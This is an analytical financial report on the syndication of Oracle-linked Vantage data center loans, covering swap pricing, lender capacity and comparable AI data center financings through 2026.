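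The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether OpenAI can pay. If it does, Oracle's cash flow should recover by about 2029, and the agencies will have been right to wait. If it can't, Oracle will owe rent on buildings that few others want, and BBB- will look far too high. Dubitsky is probably too pessimistic about the first outcome, since a B or CCC rating would suggest serious danger even with the contracts intact. But the agencies' single rating covers two very different outcomes, and lenders to the Vantage vehicles would share the losses if OpenAI couldn't pay while earning nothing extra if it did.

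### What the swap market charges to insure Oracle

The price of credit default swaps combines these views into a single figure. The buyer of a swap pays a yearly fee, and the seller covers the loss if the company defaults. At 261 basis points, insuring $10 million of Oracle's debt costs $261,000 a year. If Oracle defaulted and its bonds were then worth 40 cents on the dollar, the seller would pay $6 million. Many buyers own no Oracle bonds and are betting that the price of the swaps will rise, or protecting themselves against a broader fall in AI investments.

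Dubitsky says five-year protection against an Oracle default cost less than 60 basis points in mid-November 2025. The price jumped that December and was above 200 by September 2026, a level Koharki says it last reached in the 2008 financial crisis. It was 261 on October 8 and about 300 on November 12.

The price implies odds of default. If bondholders recover 40 percent, the usual assumption, a default costs the seller 60 percent of the amount insured. The seller breaks even when the yearly fee equals that loss multiplied by the chance of default in a year. A fee of 261 basis points therefore implies a yearly chance of 2.61 divided by 0.60, or 4.35 percent. Compounded over five years, that would give Oracle about a 20 percent chance of default.

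| Date | Price in basis points | Implied chance of default per year | Over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-November 2025 | under 60 | under 1.0% | under 5% |
| September 2026 | above 200 | above 3.3% | above 16% |
| October 8, 2026 | 261 | 4.35% | 20% |
| November 12, 2026 | about 300 | about 5.0% | about 23% |

The implied chance of default depends heavily on how much bondholders are assumed to recover. The October price would imply a 15 percent chance of default over five years if they got back 20 percent, and a 29 percent chance if they got back 60 percent.

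Swap prices imply a higher risk of default than sellers expect, because sellers charge a premium on top of their expected losses. Oracle would most likely default during a wider collapse in AI, and sellers want to be paid for the risk of losing money at the worst time. In its Wisconsin affidavit, Oracle put the chance that a BBB company meets its obligations at 99.87 percent. If that is a yearly figure, the swap price implies a default risk for Oracle more than 30 times as high as a BBB company's. Oracle is clearly riskier than the average BBB company, but the premium accounts for a large part of that gap. Demand for hedges probably raises the price further, because banks that have lent to Oracle's landlords can't buy swaps on a Vantage vehicle and may buy them on Oracle instead.

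The Vantage loans pay 250 basis points over SOFR, which no longer covers the cost of insuring against an Oracle default. When JPMorgan and MUFG were starting to sell the debt in November 2025, that insurance cost less than 60 basis points, leaving a bank with more than 190. A year later it cost about 300. By then, Oracle's own five-year notes also paid more than the Vantage loans, at 275 basis points over Treasuries, and investors could sell them at any time. A new lender would therefore have had little reason to pay full price for a piece of the $38 billion debt.

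## Did the banks sell the $38 billion in the end?

The banks seem to have found lenders for most of the $38 billion. But the sale took more than twice as long as a typical one, and several banks ended up with more Oracle-linked debt than they had planned to keep. How much JPMorgan kept is unknown.

### A crowded launch

JPMorgan and MUFG planned to open the main sale on Monday, October 27, 2025. Bloomberg's *CREDIT DAYBOOK AMERICAS* (2025) described it as the largest debt deal for AI infrastructure to come to market. The two banks had already shared out some of the risk in two rounds of underwriting, and Amodeo reported that the second had ended only that week. The main sale was meant to reach investors who had not taken part in those rounds.

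Conditions for selling the debt looked excellent. Bonds for a Meta data center in Louisiana had begun trading about a week earlier and rose by as much as 10 cents on the dollar, which gave the asset manager Pimco a paper profit of about $2 billion. The Vantage banks reportedly expected lenders to commit in December and January.

But within two weeks, a second Oracle loan was competing for the same lenders. Bloomberg's *Banks Lend $18 Billion for Oracle-Tied Data Center in New Mexico* (2025) reported on November 7 that about 20 banks were providing the money for the New Mexico campus and would now sell the debt. The four banks administering that loan, Sumitomo Mitsui, BNP Paribas, Goldman Sachs and MUFG, also had pieces of the Vantage loans, so they were asking project lenders to take on two very large loans that both depended on Oracle's rent. A lender with room for $300 million of Oracle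 exposure had to choose one loan or split the money between them. This competition could have caused some of January's slowdown, even if no lender had changed its mind about Oracle.

In December, Scott Wilcoxen, JPMorgan's global head of digital infrastructure investment banking, told Callanan and Seligson that data center deals had become too big for any one market to realistically absorb, whether for mortgage-backed bonds, asset-backed bonds or privately placed project bonds. "It's going to take all of them," he said. He was speaking about data centers generally, but JPMorgan was then selling the largest data center loan of all.

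### What the $56 billion figure measured

By early February 2026, Wallstreetcn's *Scared of being borrowed! Banks are eager to find a "buyer" for* (2026) had reported that banks were trying to sell at least $56 billion of construction loans tied to Oracle. That figure is the sum of the $38 billion for Vantage and the $18 billion for New Mexico. It includes the pieces that other lenders had already taken, so it doesn't show how much was left to sell.

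According to the article, the banks were trying to reach more buyers. One banker said they had "basically knocked on the doors of every project financing bank". Insurers and pension funds, which usually avoid unfinished projects, were next. Unnamed people said both loans had been given investment-grade ratings to attract these investors. STACK Infrastructure, which is developing the New Mexico campus, confirmed the rating for its own loan, but only the unnamed people reported one for the Vantage loans.

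Ratings for data centers under construction used to be extremely rare. Christine Brozynski, a project finance lawyer at Norton Rose Fulbright, said they were becoming common and that the parties to nearly all large data center deals now tried to get one.

Gil Luria said in January that the market had shown the Vantage loans were "not investment-grade debt." That remark needs qualifying if the loans did have an investment-grade rating, because a rating agency would have judged them safe enough even though investors wanted the returns of riskier debt. The rating may also be vulnerable to a downgrade, since S&P downgraded Oracle in July.

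Price was a separate obstacle. According to TD Cowen's January 26 note, debt for newer Oracle-linked projects, which had not yet reached investors, carried a margin of 3 to 4.5 percentage points over SOFR, compared with 2.5 for the loans then on sale. A senior project finance banker called this the "elephant in the room", because lenders could expect better terms within weeks.

With SOFR at 4.02 percent, as assumed earlier, a four-year Vantage loan would have to sell at about 98.3 cents on the dollar to yield as much as a loan paying 3 points over SOFR, and at about 93.5 cents to yield as much as one paying 4.5 points over. On $1 billion of debt, the seller would give up between $17 million and $65 million.

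An investor could thus believe that Oracle would pay, have plenty of room for the loan and still decide to wait. In the spring, Morgan Stanley's credit analysts estimated that Oracle would need more than $100 billion of additional funding through 2027 and early 2028, which gave investors another reason to wait. Investors holding out for a better return would be less worrying than a shortage of lenders, because a bank can give up some of its fee to sell the loan at a discount, but a discount won't help if lenders have reached their exposure limits.

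### The 1 percent fee

By mid-April 2026, according to press reports, more than twenty banks and other investors had joined the loans. The banks had widened their search for buyers to insurers, infrastructure funds and investors in Asia. Smaller buyers could get an upfront fee of 1 percent. Some lenders still had debt to sell, but less than $1 billion.

If the borrower drew the whole loan at once and kept it for four years, a 1 percent fee would raise a lender's return from 250 to about 279 basis points over SOFR, still below the 300 that newer projects were paying. But the Vantage vehicles draw the money in stages. If the lender receives the fee on its full commitment but has lent only half of it on average, the fee adds more than 50 basis points a year to the return on the money lent, bringing it to just over 300, the bottom of TD Cowen's range.

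So the fee was roughly what the banks needed to offer to compete with the cheapest new Oracle loans. It was $10 million for every $1 billion sold, which the underwriters could probably cover from their own fees. A bank that feared a default would have had reason to offer much more. The fee may not have been a special concession, since what the larger banks received for joining earlier is not public.

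The Financial Times reported on May 3 that some banks wanted to sell the debt at a discount to non-bank lenders, but Tech Newsday and MT Newswires give no prices in their accounts of the article. The discount could have been as small as the April fee or large enough to suggest serious trouble.

### More than 50 lenders, and banks still stuck

Vantage, the developer, gave the most favorable account. According to *Oracle's $300 Billion OpenAI Agreement Faces Financing Constraints Amid Analyst Optimism*, an unsigned news summary for people learning English, Vantage said the Texas and Wisconsin loans were largely syndicated in the fourth quarter of 2025. The company said more than 50 lenders were involved and that it expected the loans to close in the second quarter of 2026.

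Vantage has an interest in making its borrowing look easy, and a rewritten summary may not preserve its exact words. Still, "largely syndicated" by the end of December fits well with what Business Insider's source said in January, that the sale was successful and nearly finished. The phrase could still mean that a sizable amount was unsold. If the banks had sold 90 percent, they would have had $3.8 billion left to sell.

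The count of more than 50 lenders may differ from the reports of more than 20 because the two figures cover different groups. The lower one may leave out the banks that joined in the underwriting rounds, or include an investment firm once where Vantage counted each of its funds. Twenty lenders would have to take an average of $1.9 billion each, a lot to risk on one tenant, while 50 would average $760 million. The higher number is therefore easier to believe for the loans as a whole, although the leading banks surely hold more than the average.

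The Wall Street Journal gave a much less favorable account on April 23, in a report about lenders hitting their exposure limits. According to EMARKETER's *AI data centers prove a catch-22 for banks*, which summarized the report, the banks were left with more of the debt than they had expected.

Both accounts can be true because banks were selling the same debt more than once. Wells Fargo, Goldman Sachs and the others in the first round joined as underwriters and presumably meant to resell part of what they took. Suppose one of them took $3 billion from JPMorgan in October, planned to keep $1 billion and found buyers for $1.2 billion. Vantage would have all the lenders it needs and JPMorgan would have sold $3 billion, but the other bank would be left with $800 million it doesn't want.

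This also helps interpret the April figure of "less than $1 billion". If that was the total left to sell across all the lenders, they had placed more than 97 percent of the package. If it was the amount left at each lender, and all seven banks named in October were still selling, nearly $7 billion, or 18 percent of the package, could have remained unsold. The second reading fits the Journal's account better. Even then, more than four-fifths of the debt had gone to lenders willing to keep it.

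An unsold remainder of that size is a small share of the $38 billion, but it matters to the bank that holds it. If a bank will lend at most $2 billion against Oracle's rent and is stuck with an extra $800 million, it can lend two-fifths less to the next Oracle campus. Later projects could therefore be harder to finance even if the sale succeeds for Vantage.

Other evidence suggests that banks held more Oracle risk than they liked. Fortune (2025) reported in December that Morgan Stanley's researchers thought lenders to Oracle's construction projects were probably a major reason for the jump in the price of Oracle's credit default swaps, which insure against a default by Oracle. A bank has less reason to buy this insurance if it expects to sell its loans soon. By late March, the swaps cost roughly four times as much as in late September.

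In September 2026 the Financial Times was still reporting that banks had kept more Oracle-linked debt than they had planned, according to *甲骨文180亿美元银团贷款分销停滞，贷款报价跌至面值九折* (2026), an AI-generated article on the Chinese financial site 金融界. The article covers the New Mexico loan and gives no figure for Vantage. But with the Journal's report in April, two newspapers had described the same problem five months apart, which is much stronger evidence than the single unnamed source in January.

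### When did the loans close?

"Closing" a large loan can mean that the borrower and lenders sign the loan agreement and make the money available, or that the arranger finishes selling the loan. The coverage often leaves unclear which of these happened, and none of these accounts gives a separate closing date for Texas or Wisconsin.

In November 2025 the Financial Times expected the banks to close the loans within weeks. Business Insider wrote in January that JPMorgan had "recently led a pack of lenders to extend" the money, which suggests that the loans had closed. But in April Vantage expected them to close by the end of June.

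If Vantage meant the end of the sale, the accounts are consistent, because the banks had already provided the loans and only the search for more lenders continued. If it meant the loan agreements, the projects were relying in January on the banks' promises to lend, and Vantage would have paid its builders from the owners' equity or temporary borrowing.

Under the second interpretation, the debt would also be due later. A four-year term starting in the second quarter of 2026 would end in spring 2030 instead of late 2029, or with both extensions, in spring 2032 instead of late 2031. Oracle would have a little more time to improve its finances before Vantage needed to refinance. Business Insider's wording makes the earlier dates slightly more likely.

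### The claim that the debt sat unsold for six months

The most misleading claim about the sale also came from the Financial Times article of May 3, which reported that lenders including JPMorgan and MUFG had spent more than six months distributing the $38 billion. May 3 was six months and a week after the planned launch on October 27, so the figure is just the age of the sale. Dozens of lenders joined during that time.

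Tech Newsday changed the wording slightly, writing that the banks had spent more than six months "attempting to distribute" the debt. The Decoder's *Building AI data centers is becoming a stress test for banks* more carefully reported that the banks had spent months trying to spread portions of the loans more widely.

By October the meaning had changed. SnipVote's *Banks are now trying to offload the AI data center debt* (2026) carried two AI-written summaries of the same story. In one, banks had been "unable to distribute" the package for more than six months. In the other, it "has sat undistributed for six months". Neither can be right if Vantage had more than 50 lenders in April, or even only 20.

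The second summary also put the price of Oracle's swaps at 151 basis points, although it had reached 261 a week earlier, so the summary was probably repeating figures from the spring. It claimed the market was repricing the debt as "distressed", a word loan traders usually keep for prices below about 80 cents on the dollar. Nothing in the reporting from April or May suggests a price close to that for the Vantage loans. Even the New Mexico loan, whose sale had stalled, was on offer at 89 to 91 cents in September.

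The May coverage also attributed banks' caution partly to local opposition to data centers. Tech Newsday cited a statewide ban that Maine's lawmakers had passed in April, but The Decoder pointed out that the governor had vetoed it on April 24. The ban does little to explain the slow sale, which had already slowed by January, and it would not have affected campuses in Texas or Wisconsin.

### How much did JPMorgan keep?

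JPMorgan declined to comment when Bloomberg reported on the launch, and it did not immediately respond to MT Newswires in May. Press accounts list it among the banks that struggled to sell the debt, but they give no figure for how much it kept.

JPMorgan's size limits how much the answer matters to it. The table shows what holding different shares of the $38 billion would mean for the bank, assuming the borrower has drawn the full amount.

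| Share kept | Amount | Yearly income from the 250-point margin | Loss if sold at 90 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | $1.9 billion | $48 million | $190 million |
| 10 percent | $3.8 billion | $95 million | $380 million |
| 20 percent | $7.6 billion | $190 million | $760 million |

Even the largest of these holdings would be under 4 percent of JPMorgan's capital, well within its legal lending limit. A $760 million loss would embarrass the bank but not threaten it. JPMorgan could hold out for a good price, which a smaller underwriter could not do.

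JPMorgan's stronger reason to sell is that it wants to keep lending. The bank expects investment-grade bond markets to supply more than $2.1 trillion for data centers over five years, and junk bonds and leveraged loans to supply about $350 billion more, according to 金融界. A bank that hopes to arrange much of that financing needs room on its books for construction loans.

In May, JPMorgan and other banks were exploring private loan sales and significant risk transfers, in which banks pay investors to bear part of a loan's possible losses. Fortune had listed JPMorgan among the US banks that marketed such transfers in 2025, so this was not an emergency measure. PERE Credit's *Real estate private credit gets its chance to offer a data center* reported that banks behind Oracle-backed projects were also offering stakes to private lenders that specialize in commercial property. These lenders can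 assess a building and a lease, and they aren't subject to banks' regulatory limits on lending against one tenant.

JPMorgan was still marketing a risk transfer in late November 2026, thirteen months after the Vantage launch. The loans it covers may or may not include the bank's share of the $38 billion.

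## Did other AI data centers find lenders more easily?

Several found lenders more easily, at least until the spring of 2026. In October 2025, less than two weeks before JPMorgan opened the main Vantage sale, Meta raised $27 billion of debt for a campus in Louisiana, and investors were soon paying well above face value for it. Oracle therefore seems to have been the main obstacle to JPMorgan's sale that winter. But by July 2026 Meta had to offer a yield more common on junk bonds, so lenders had also become warier of AI data centers in general.

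None of the comparisons is clean, because every project differs from the Vantage campuses in more than its tenant.

### JPMorgan's earlier loans for Abilene

Lenders had financed projects backed by Oracle's rent before. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing* (2025) describes a $2.3 billion construction loan that JPMorgan arranged for the first phase of the Abilene campus. A group led by JPMorgan lent $7.1 billion for the second phase, according to CoStar's *First Stargate data center project lands $7.1 billion construction loan*. The Information, which first reported the larger loan, saw it as a sign that lenders were still interested.

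Those loans totaled about $9.4 billion, much less than Vantage's, and were probably safer. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl on $15 Billion Data Center Development* (2025) puts the joint venture behind all eight buildings at $15 billion. If that is the full cost, the loans cover a little under two-thirds of it. The campus could then lose more than a third of its value before the lenders lost anything, compared with about 12 percent at Frontier.

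Timing also favored Abilene. In early 2025 Oracle had not yet signed its $300 billion contract with OpenAI, and few banks probably held much debt that depended on Oracle's rent payments. The Abilene loans show that banks had no basic objection to Oracle as a tenant. Banks could have hesitated later because Oracle's finances had weakened or because they had already lent so much against its rent. Both happened in the same months, so the Abilene loans can't be used to tell which was the reason.

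### Michigan without Blue Owl

Oracle's campus in Saline Township, Michigan, more closely resembles Frontier and Lighthouse. It will have more than a gigawatt of capacity, Oracle will lease it to serve OpenAI, and debt covers $14 billion of the $16 billion cost, almost the same share as at Frontier. The developer, Related Digital, secured the financing about six months after the project was announced in October 2025.

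Blue Owl, the investment firm behind many of Oracle's largest campuses, did not take part in the Michigan deal. On December 17, Business Recorder's *Oracle data center plan hit as Blue Owl walks* (2025) cited one unnamed source who said Blue Owl's talks with lenders and Oracle had broken down. The source said Blue Owl considered the leases less favorable than those in its earlier Oracle deals. Oracle gave a different account in Bloomberg's *Oracle Says Blue Owl Not in Michigan Deal, Talks on Track* (2025), saying that Related Digital had chosen "the best equity partner from a competitive group of options" and that the final talks were on schedule.

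Both accounts could be true, because Blue Owl may have asked for better terms than a rival did. But Oracle made the financing sound easier than it was. In January, Bloomberg's *Blackstone Weighs Bigger Role for Oracle’s Michigan Data Center* (2026) reported that other investors had been put off by the risks. Blackstone, the investment firm that replaced Blue Owl, was considering lending to the project as well as owning part of it. It eventually invested about $2 billion in equity, half the amount it had first considered, according to Bisnow's *Related, Oracle Finalizing $16B Data Center Financing Deal*.

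Blue Owl's absence is weak evidence about lenders. As an owner, it would have taken losses before lenders did, so it had reason to be choosier than a bank. The Information reported that Blue Owl was also dealing with investors in one of its small funds who wanted their money back, and that it had abandoned a merger that would have cut the value of their holdings by about 20 percent. Township officials at first rejected the land-use changes the campus needed, and Blackstone paused its talks until the dispute was settled late in 2025.

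The lenders' demands are better evidence of how they saw Oracle. According to Bisnow, they wanted the leases changed so that Oracle would have to pay even if it didn't use all the space. They seem to have got much of what they wanted, since the final leases have the fixed start date for rent that KBRA described.

Bank of America had planned a construction loan, as at the Vantage campuses. Late in 2025 Dan Ivascyn, Pimco's chief investment officer, was willing to make Pimco the main buyer if the debt was instead issued as long-term bonds that matched Oracle's lease, according to a Bloomberg article carried by Advisor Perspectives (2026). Other investors were initially interested in shorter, cheaper debt. But some banks were already struggling to sell their Oracle-linked loans, and months later Bank of America returned to Pimco and accepted its terms.

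Those unsold loans very likely included Vantage's, which were the largest. If so, JPMorgan's slow sale helped push up the cost of the next Oracle campus.

Bank of America priced the bonds on April 24, 2026. They pay 7.5 percent, mature in 2045 and sold at 98.75 cents on the dollar, and Pimco took about $10 billion of the $14 billion, according to The Star's *Oracle's US$16bil data centre financing wraps* (2026). Paul Hastings (2026), the law firm that advised the banks, confirms the interest rate and names the borrower as RD Michigan Property Owner I LLC, which Related Digital and Blackstone own together. The deal closed on April 30, according to Gibson Dunn (2026), Related Digital's law firm.

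At that price, the bonds yield about 7.65 percent, given their repayment schedule. The Michigan owners pay $1.05 billion a year in interest, about $137 million more than they would at the 6.52 percent used earlier for the Vantage loans. Part of the difference pays for a rate that is fixed for 19 years and for not having to refinance, and part is probably the extra cost of finding someone to take on more Oracle risk.

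The Michigan deal is consistent with banks being near their limits for Oracle, because Pimco, a fund manager without those limits, was willing to put $10 billion into a single Oracle campus. But Pimco also insisted on a high yield and on controlling the terms, which it would have had less reason to do if it trusted Oracle completely. The deal also depended on one buyer for about 70 percent of the bonds. The Financial Times reported on the day of the sale that investors were pushing for a higher yield amid concern about Oracle's debt load and the recent surge in AI borrowing, according to Newsquawk's *Investors reportedly pushing for a higher yield* (2026).

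Related Digital was also lucky that its bonds were priced four days before the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed its own targets for new users and sales. Oracle's bonds fell along with those of SoftBank and CoreWeave, according to Treasury & Risk (2026). By late July the Michigan bonds had dropped to around 95 cents on the dollar, a yield of about 8.1 percent. On $10 billion of bonds, that is a paper loss of about $375 million for Pimco, before counting interest.

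### Microsoft replaces Oracle in Abilene

The planned expansion at Abilene comes closest to a controlled test, because the land and the developer stayed the same while the tenant changed. After Oracle and OpenAI dropped the expansion in March 2026, Nvidia helped the developer, Crusoe, in its discussions with Meta, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026). Microsoft took the site instead, and Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* (2026) lists it as under construction in July and projects a capital cost of $25.5 billion by the end of 2027.

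This fits the Wall Street Journal's report, cited by Benzinga, that lenders' reluctance to accept Oracle as a tenant pushed Crusoe toward Microsoft. If lenders had been unwilling to finance more AI data centers, changing the tenant would not have helped much.

However, Microsoft may not have needed lenders. It has S&P's highest rating, AAA, and could pay for a campus of this size from its own cash. Epoch AI describes the site as "acquired" by Microsoft, which could mean a lease or a purchase. No loan for the expansion under Microsoft has been made public. OpenAI's changing needs might also have ended the Oracle deal even if debt had been cheap. The expansion supports the view that Oracle was harder to finance than Microsoft, but it doesn't show that banks were eager to lend once Microsoft replaced Oracle.

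### Meta's bonds in October and July

Meta's Louisiana campus, Hyperion, belongs to a special-purpose vehicle owned by Blue Owl and Meta. InforCapital puts its funding at $27 billion of debt and about $2.5 billion of equity. Equity is about 8 percent of the total, less than at Frontier, so a bigger equity cushion can't explain why the debt sold so well. Pimco started with about $18 billion of the bonds and sold more than $1 billion of them as the price rose, according to The Real Deal's *Pimco rakes in $2B windfall on Meta’s data center debt* (2025).

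Meta's credit is a better explanation. The DESK's *Origination* gives Meta's S&P rating as AA-, five steps above Oracle's BBB at the time. Meta also promised to reimburse investors for losses if the campus has fallen below a certain value when Meta ends the lease early or chooses not to renew it. That promise helped the bonds get an A+ rating, one step below Meta's. No similar promise has been reported in Oracle's leases.

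Investors clearly had money for AI data centers when JPMorgan started selling the Vantage loans, though most of it was in the bond market and not at banks. Meta sold another $30 billion of ordinary bonds at the end of October, and Alphabet sold $25 billion in early November. Over roughly the same period, however, an index of Oracle's older debt fell almost 5 percent from its mid-September level, according to The Irish Times' *Investor angst over Big Tech’s AI spending spills into bond market* (2025).

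Nine months later, Meta used nearly the same structure again for a campus in El Paso, Texas, with BlackRock holding 80 percent of the vehicle. JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley led the sale of $12.55 billion of bonds. According to Advisor Perspectives' *BlackRock Dodges AI Bond-Trading Flop After Offering Junk Yields* (2026), the bonds yielded 7.534 percent and drew orders for only 1.6 times the amount on offer, compared with an average of about four times for bond sales that year. Their price rose once trading began, so investors wanted them at that yield.

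Capacity's *Meta's $12bn El Paso bond exposes AI debt repricing* (2026) argues that neither Meta's credit nor the deal's structure had deteriorated. If so, the yield was higher because Meta, Oracle and others were trying to sell investors a lot of similar debt at once. In April, Meta had already paid a higher risk premium on nearly every part of a $25 billion sale of ordinary bonds than it had in October. Orders peaked at $96 billion, down from about $125 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Sells $25 Billion of Debt as Investor Worry, Fatigue Builds* (2026).

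Prices from the last week of July help to separate the effect of the market from the effect of the tenant:

| Bond | Tenant | Approximate yield |
|---|---|---|
| Louisiana, due 2049 | Meta | 7.1 percent |
| El Paso | Meta | 7.5 percent |
| Michigan, due 2045 | Oracle | 8.1 percent |

The Louisiana figure comes from the roughly 0.4-point gap Bloomberg reported between Meta's two bonds. Capacity describes yields above 7 percent as a marked jump from Meta's October terms, so the Louisiana bonds had probably lost all their early gain and fallen below face value. That loss had nothing to do with Oracle's rent, though worries about Oracle may have made investors more nervous about other borrowers too.

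In the same week, the debt for Oracle's campus paid 0.6 to 1 percentage point more than the debt for Meta's. On $38 billion, a gap of that size would cost between $228 million and $380 million a year. Some of the gap reflects Meta's guarantee, the different repayment schedules and Pimco's ownership of most of the Michigan bonds, which could make them harder to trade. The part due to Oracle itself is therefore probably smaller, a surprisingly modest premium for a tenant that S&P by then rated six steps below Meta.

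### Smaller borrowers and new lenders

Borrowers with much weaker credit than Meta also raised money in 2026. Buyers ordered more than three times the amount on offer in a junk bond sale for two Indiana data centers, the largest AI-related sale of its kind in dollars, according to White & Case's *High yield bond markets ride the data center boom*. Low credit quality alone evidently did not deter lenders if the return was high enough. The Vantage loans, at 250 basis points over SOFR, paid lenders much less for the risk.

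Lenders were still willing to make the type of loan that Vantage probably used. The Energy Mag's *Nscale Secures $3 Billion Debt Package for US AI Data Centers* describes two delayed-draw loans, both rated investment grade, to the AI cloud company Nscale for sites in Texas and North Carolina. But the package was less than a tenth of the size of Vantage's, much of it pays for chips, and Nscale did not disclose the interest rates.

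Vantage could still borrow after JPMorgan's slow sale. In September 2026 it announced a $2 billion credit line from a dozen insurers and other institutions. The line lasts five years, and three sites in early development initially secure it, according to *Vantage's $2 Billion Is Not Backed by Data Centers. Not Yet* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). When a site gets its own financing, Vantage repays what it borrowed and can borrow again for another site.

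The Financial Times had reported four days earlier that Vantage was seeking the money from the asset managers Pimco and PGIM as Wall Street banks limited their exposure. Vantage has not confirmed either name, but its chief financial officer, Scott Beasley, said the line had "a broader and more diverse investor base".

Insurers are unlikely to have lent against unfinished sites if they doubted Vantage as a developer. The credit line therefore makes it more likely that the earlier difficulty came from Oracle, banks' limits or the size of the loans. Which of these was responsible is unclear, because Vantage did not identify the sites, their tenants or the interest rate. Lenders also had to commit an average of about $167 million each, compared with $760 million if 50 lenders shared the $38 billion.

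The Texas and Wisconsin loans are more likely to have closed in 2026 than Business Insider's wording suggested. Vantage said it had closed more than $40 billion of debt and equity that year, but the deals that Global Data Center Hub lists come to only about $5 billion. Adding the $38 billion in Texas and Wisconsin loans gives about $43 billion, though Vantage may have had other large deals that year. If the loans did close in 2026, they would first come due in 2030.

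JPMorgan, meanwhile, was looking for lenders to a much riskier customer. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *JPMorgan leads a $5B debt package for Volta's AI data centre buildout* that in August 2026 the bank began gauging interest in $5 billion of debt for Volta, a seven-month-old company building AI data centers. Anthropic has agreed to pay Volta $10 billion over six years for computing. But Volta's lease on its first campus, in Norway, runs for 16 years, and it can't leave before the tenth. To cover at least four years of rent, it will have to persuade Anthropic to stay or find another customer. Oracle has a similar gap between its OpenAI contract and its leases.

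The Volta package suggests that JPMorgan still thought it could sell AI data center debt. The bank had only started looking for buyers, so the package does not yet show that anyone wanted the debt. It is also unclear whether JPMorgan had promised to provide the money itself, as it did for Vantage.

### The deals side by side

The table leaves unknown figures blank. Ratings are S&P's at the time of each deal.

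| Project | Debt | Tenant | Tenant's rating | Price | Type of lender | Time to sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vantage, Texas and Wisconsin | $38 billion | Oracle | BBB | 2.5 points over SOFR | Mainly banks | More than six months |
| Abilene, 2025 | $9.4 billion | Oracle | BBB | | Group led by JPMorgan | |
| Michigan | $14 billion | Oracle | BBB | 7.65 percent | Pimco and other institutions | At least three months |
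| Meta, Louisiana | $27 billion | Meta | AA- | | Pimco and other institutions | |
| Meta, El Paso | $12.55 billion | Meta | AA- | 7.53 percent | Bond investors | A few days |
| Vantage credit line | $2 billion | | | | Insurers and other institutions | |
| Volta | $5 billion sought | Volta | | | | Only begun in August 2026 |

The Vantage loans were the largest in the table, and Vantage was asking banks to provide most of the money. The only other deal above $20 billion, in Louisiana, went to bond investors, who don't face banks' legal lending limits. So even if Oracle had been as creditworthy as Meta, a $38 billion bank loan might have sold slowly. None of these deals was a similarly large bank loan for a Meta or Microsoft campus, which would be the best test of this.

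### How much debt investors had to absorb

UBS counted $125 billion of AI data center and project financing in 2025 up to November, compared with $15 billion in the same period of 2024, according to *Five debt hotspots in the AI data centre boom* (2025), a Reuters article in The Star. The Vantage loans and the New Mexico loan, which both depend on Oracle, together equal about 45 percent of the 2025 figure.

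Technology companies were also borrowing heavily in their own names. Alphabet, Amazon, Oracle, Meta and Microsoft issued about $121 billion of bonds in 2025, three times as much as in 2020, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune cites a Moody's estimate that the five had committed $662 billion to data center leases that had not yet started. Oracle had the weakest credit of the five, but its commitments of $248 billion in November 2025 equaled more than a third of that total.

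If an investor financed new campuses in proportion to those leases, more than a third of its money would depend on Oracle's rent. Portfolio managers usually want to limit their exposure to any one business or sector (Insurance Journal, 2026).

JPMorgan's forecast, as 金融界 reported it, implies that data centers will borrow about $490 billion a year through bonds and leveraged loans over five years. UBS's project total and the five companies' bonds add up to $246 billion for 2025, about half that amount. The categories don't match exactly, and JPMorgan has some reason to be optimistic because it earns fees from arranging this kind of debt. But lenders would have to keep buying at the 2025 pace every year to meet even half the forecast.

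By autumn 2026, lenders were pulling back from other AI borrowers as well as Oracle. Banks and loan investors had tightened terms for AI projects even when a large technology company guaranteed repayment, according to The Culled Criterion's *Credit Desks Cool on AI Debt After the Ballot Shock* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a Reuters report. Some AI cloud companies had shelved bond sales. A week later, Techkoll's *Banker säljer skulder kopplade till datacenter och AI-chip* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that banks were selling data center and chip debt to reduce their exposure, as public opposition threatened large projects.

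Those reports came ten months after Business Insider's article and followed a fall in technology shares, so they can't explain why the Vantage sale slowed in January. They do support Dhaval Shah's warning about banks' limits on data center lending.

Lending to other tenants may also spread the risk less than it appears to. In *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*, Schmedders (2026) points out that different deals can depend on the same customer. A bank that turned down an Oracle campus and then financed both Volta and the Google-backed Texas campus that Colliander described would depend on Anthropic instead of OpenAI.

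Regulators and investors can't easily add up these connections. The Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, found that much of the borrowing sits in privately funded vehicles backed by long leases and purchase commitments, according to Capacity. This borrowing therefore doesn't appear as ordinary company debt. Moody's has also warned that short initial leases and guarantees of a building's value can hide part of what technology companies owe. Neither finding shows how much of the debt banks hold. A bank can count its own loans that depend on Oracle, but it can't easily tell how close other lenders are to their limits until it tries to sell them part of a loan.

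## What happened to the loans after delays were reported?

The loans' prices fell, most of all for the most troubled campus. In mid-November 2026, people familiar with the sales expected the $18 billion New Mexico loan to sell for about 85 cents on the dollar, while the Texas and Wisconsin loans were being offered at more than 90 cents. 星島日報 reported both figures, citing the Financial Times. They appear to be the first published prices for any of the $38 billion in debt that JPMorgan and MUFG underwrote.

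The New Mexico loan is the best available comparison for the Vantage loans. Oracle is the tenant in both cases, and several of the same banks are lenders. The terms under discussion for New Mexico in November 2025, as Construction Owners reported them, also matched those reported for Vantage, including the two one-year extensions. The clearest difference is that the New Mexico campus has buildings but no power.

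### A campus waiting for gas

The New Mexico campus, which its developers call Project Jupiter, is in Santa Teresa, Doña Ana County, and would generate its own electricity. The first plan used gas turbines and diesel generators, but in April 2026 Oracle (2026) announced that Bloom Energy fuel cells with a capacity of up to 2.45 gigawatts would replace them. Fuel cells still need a steady supply of gas, but they make electricity from it through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. Oracle said they would use much less water and protect local air quality.

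Energy Transfer, a Texas pipeline company, asked federal regulators early in 2026 for permission to build a pipeline to the site. Part of the route crosses state trust land, and New Mexico's land commissioner, Stephanie Garcia Richard, refused access in March. In July she turned down a request to reconsider (Schulz, *New Mexico land commissioner again rejects pipeline request for Project Jupiter*, 2026). She refused because the pipeline would earn the state very little and might harm the land, according to D'Ammassa (*NM land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter pipeline again*, 2026).

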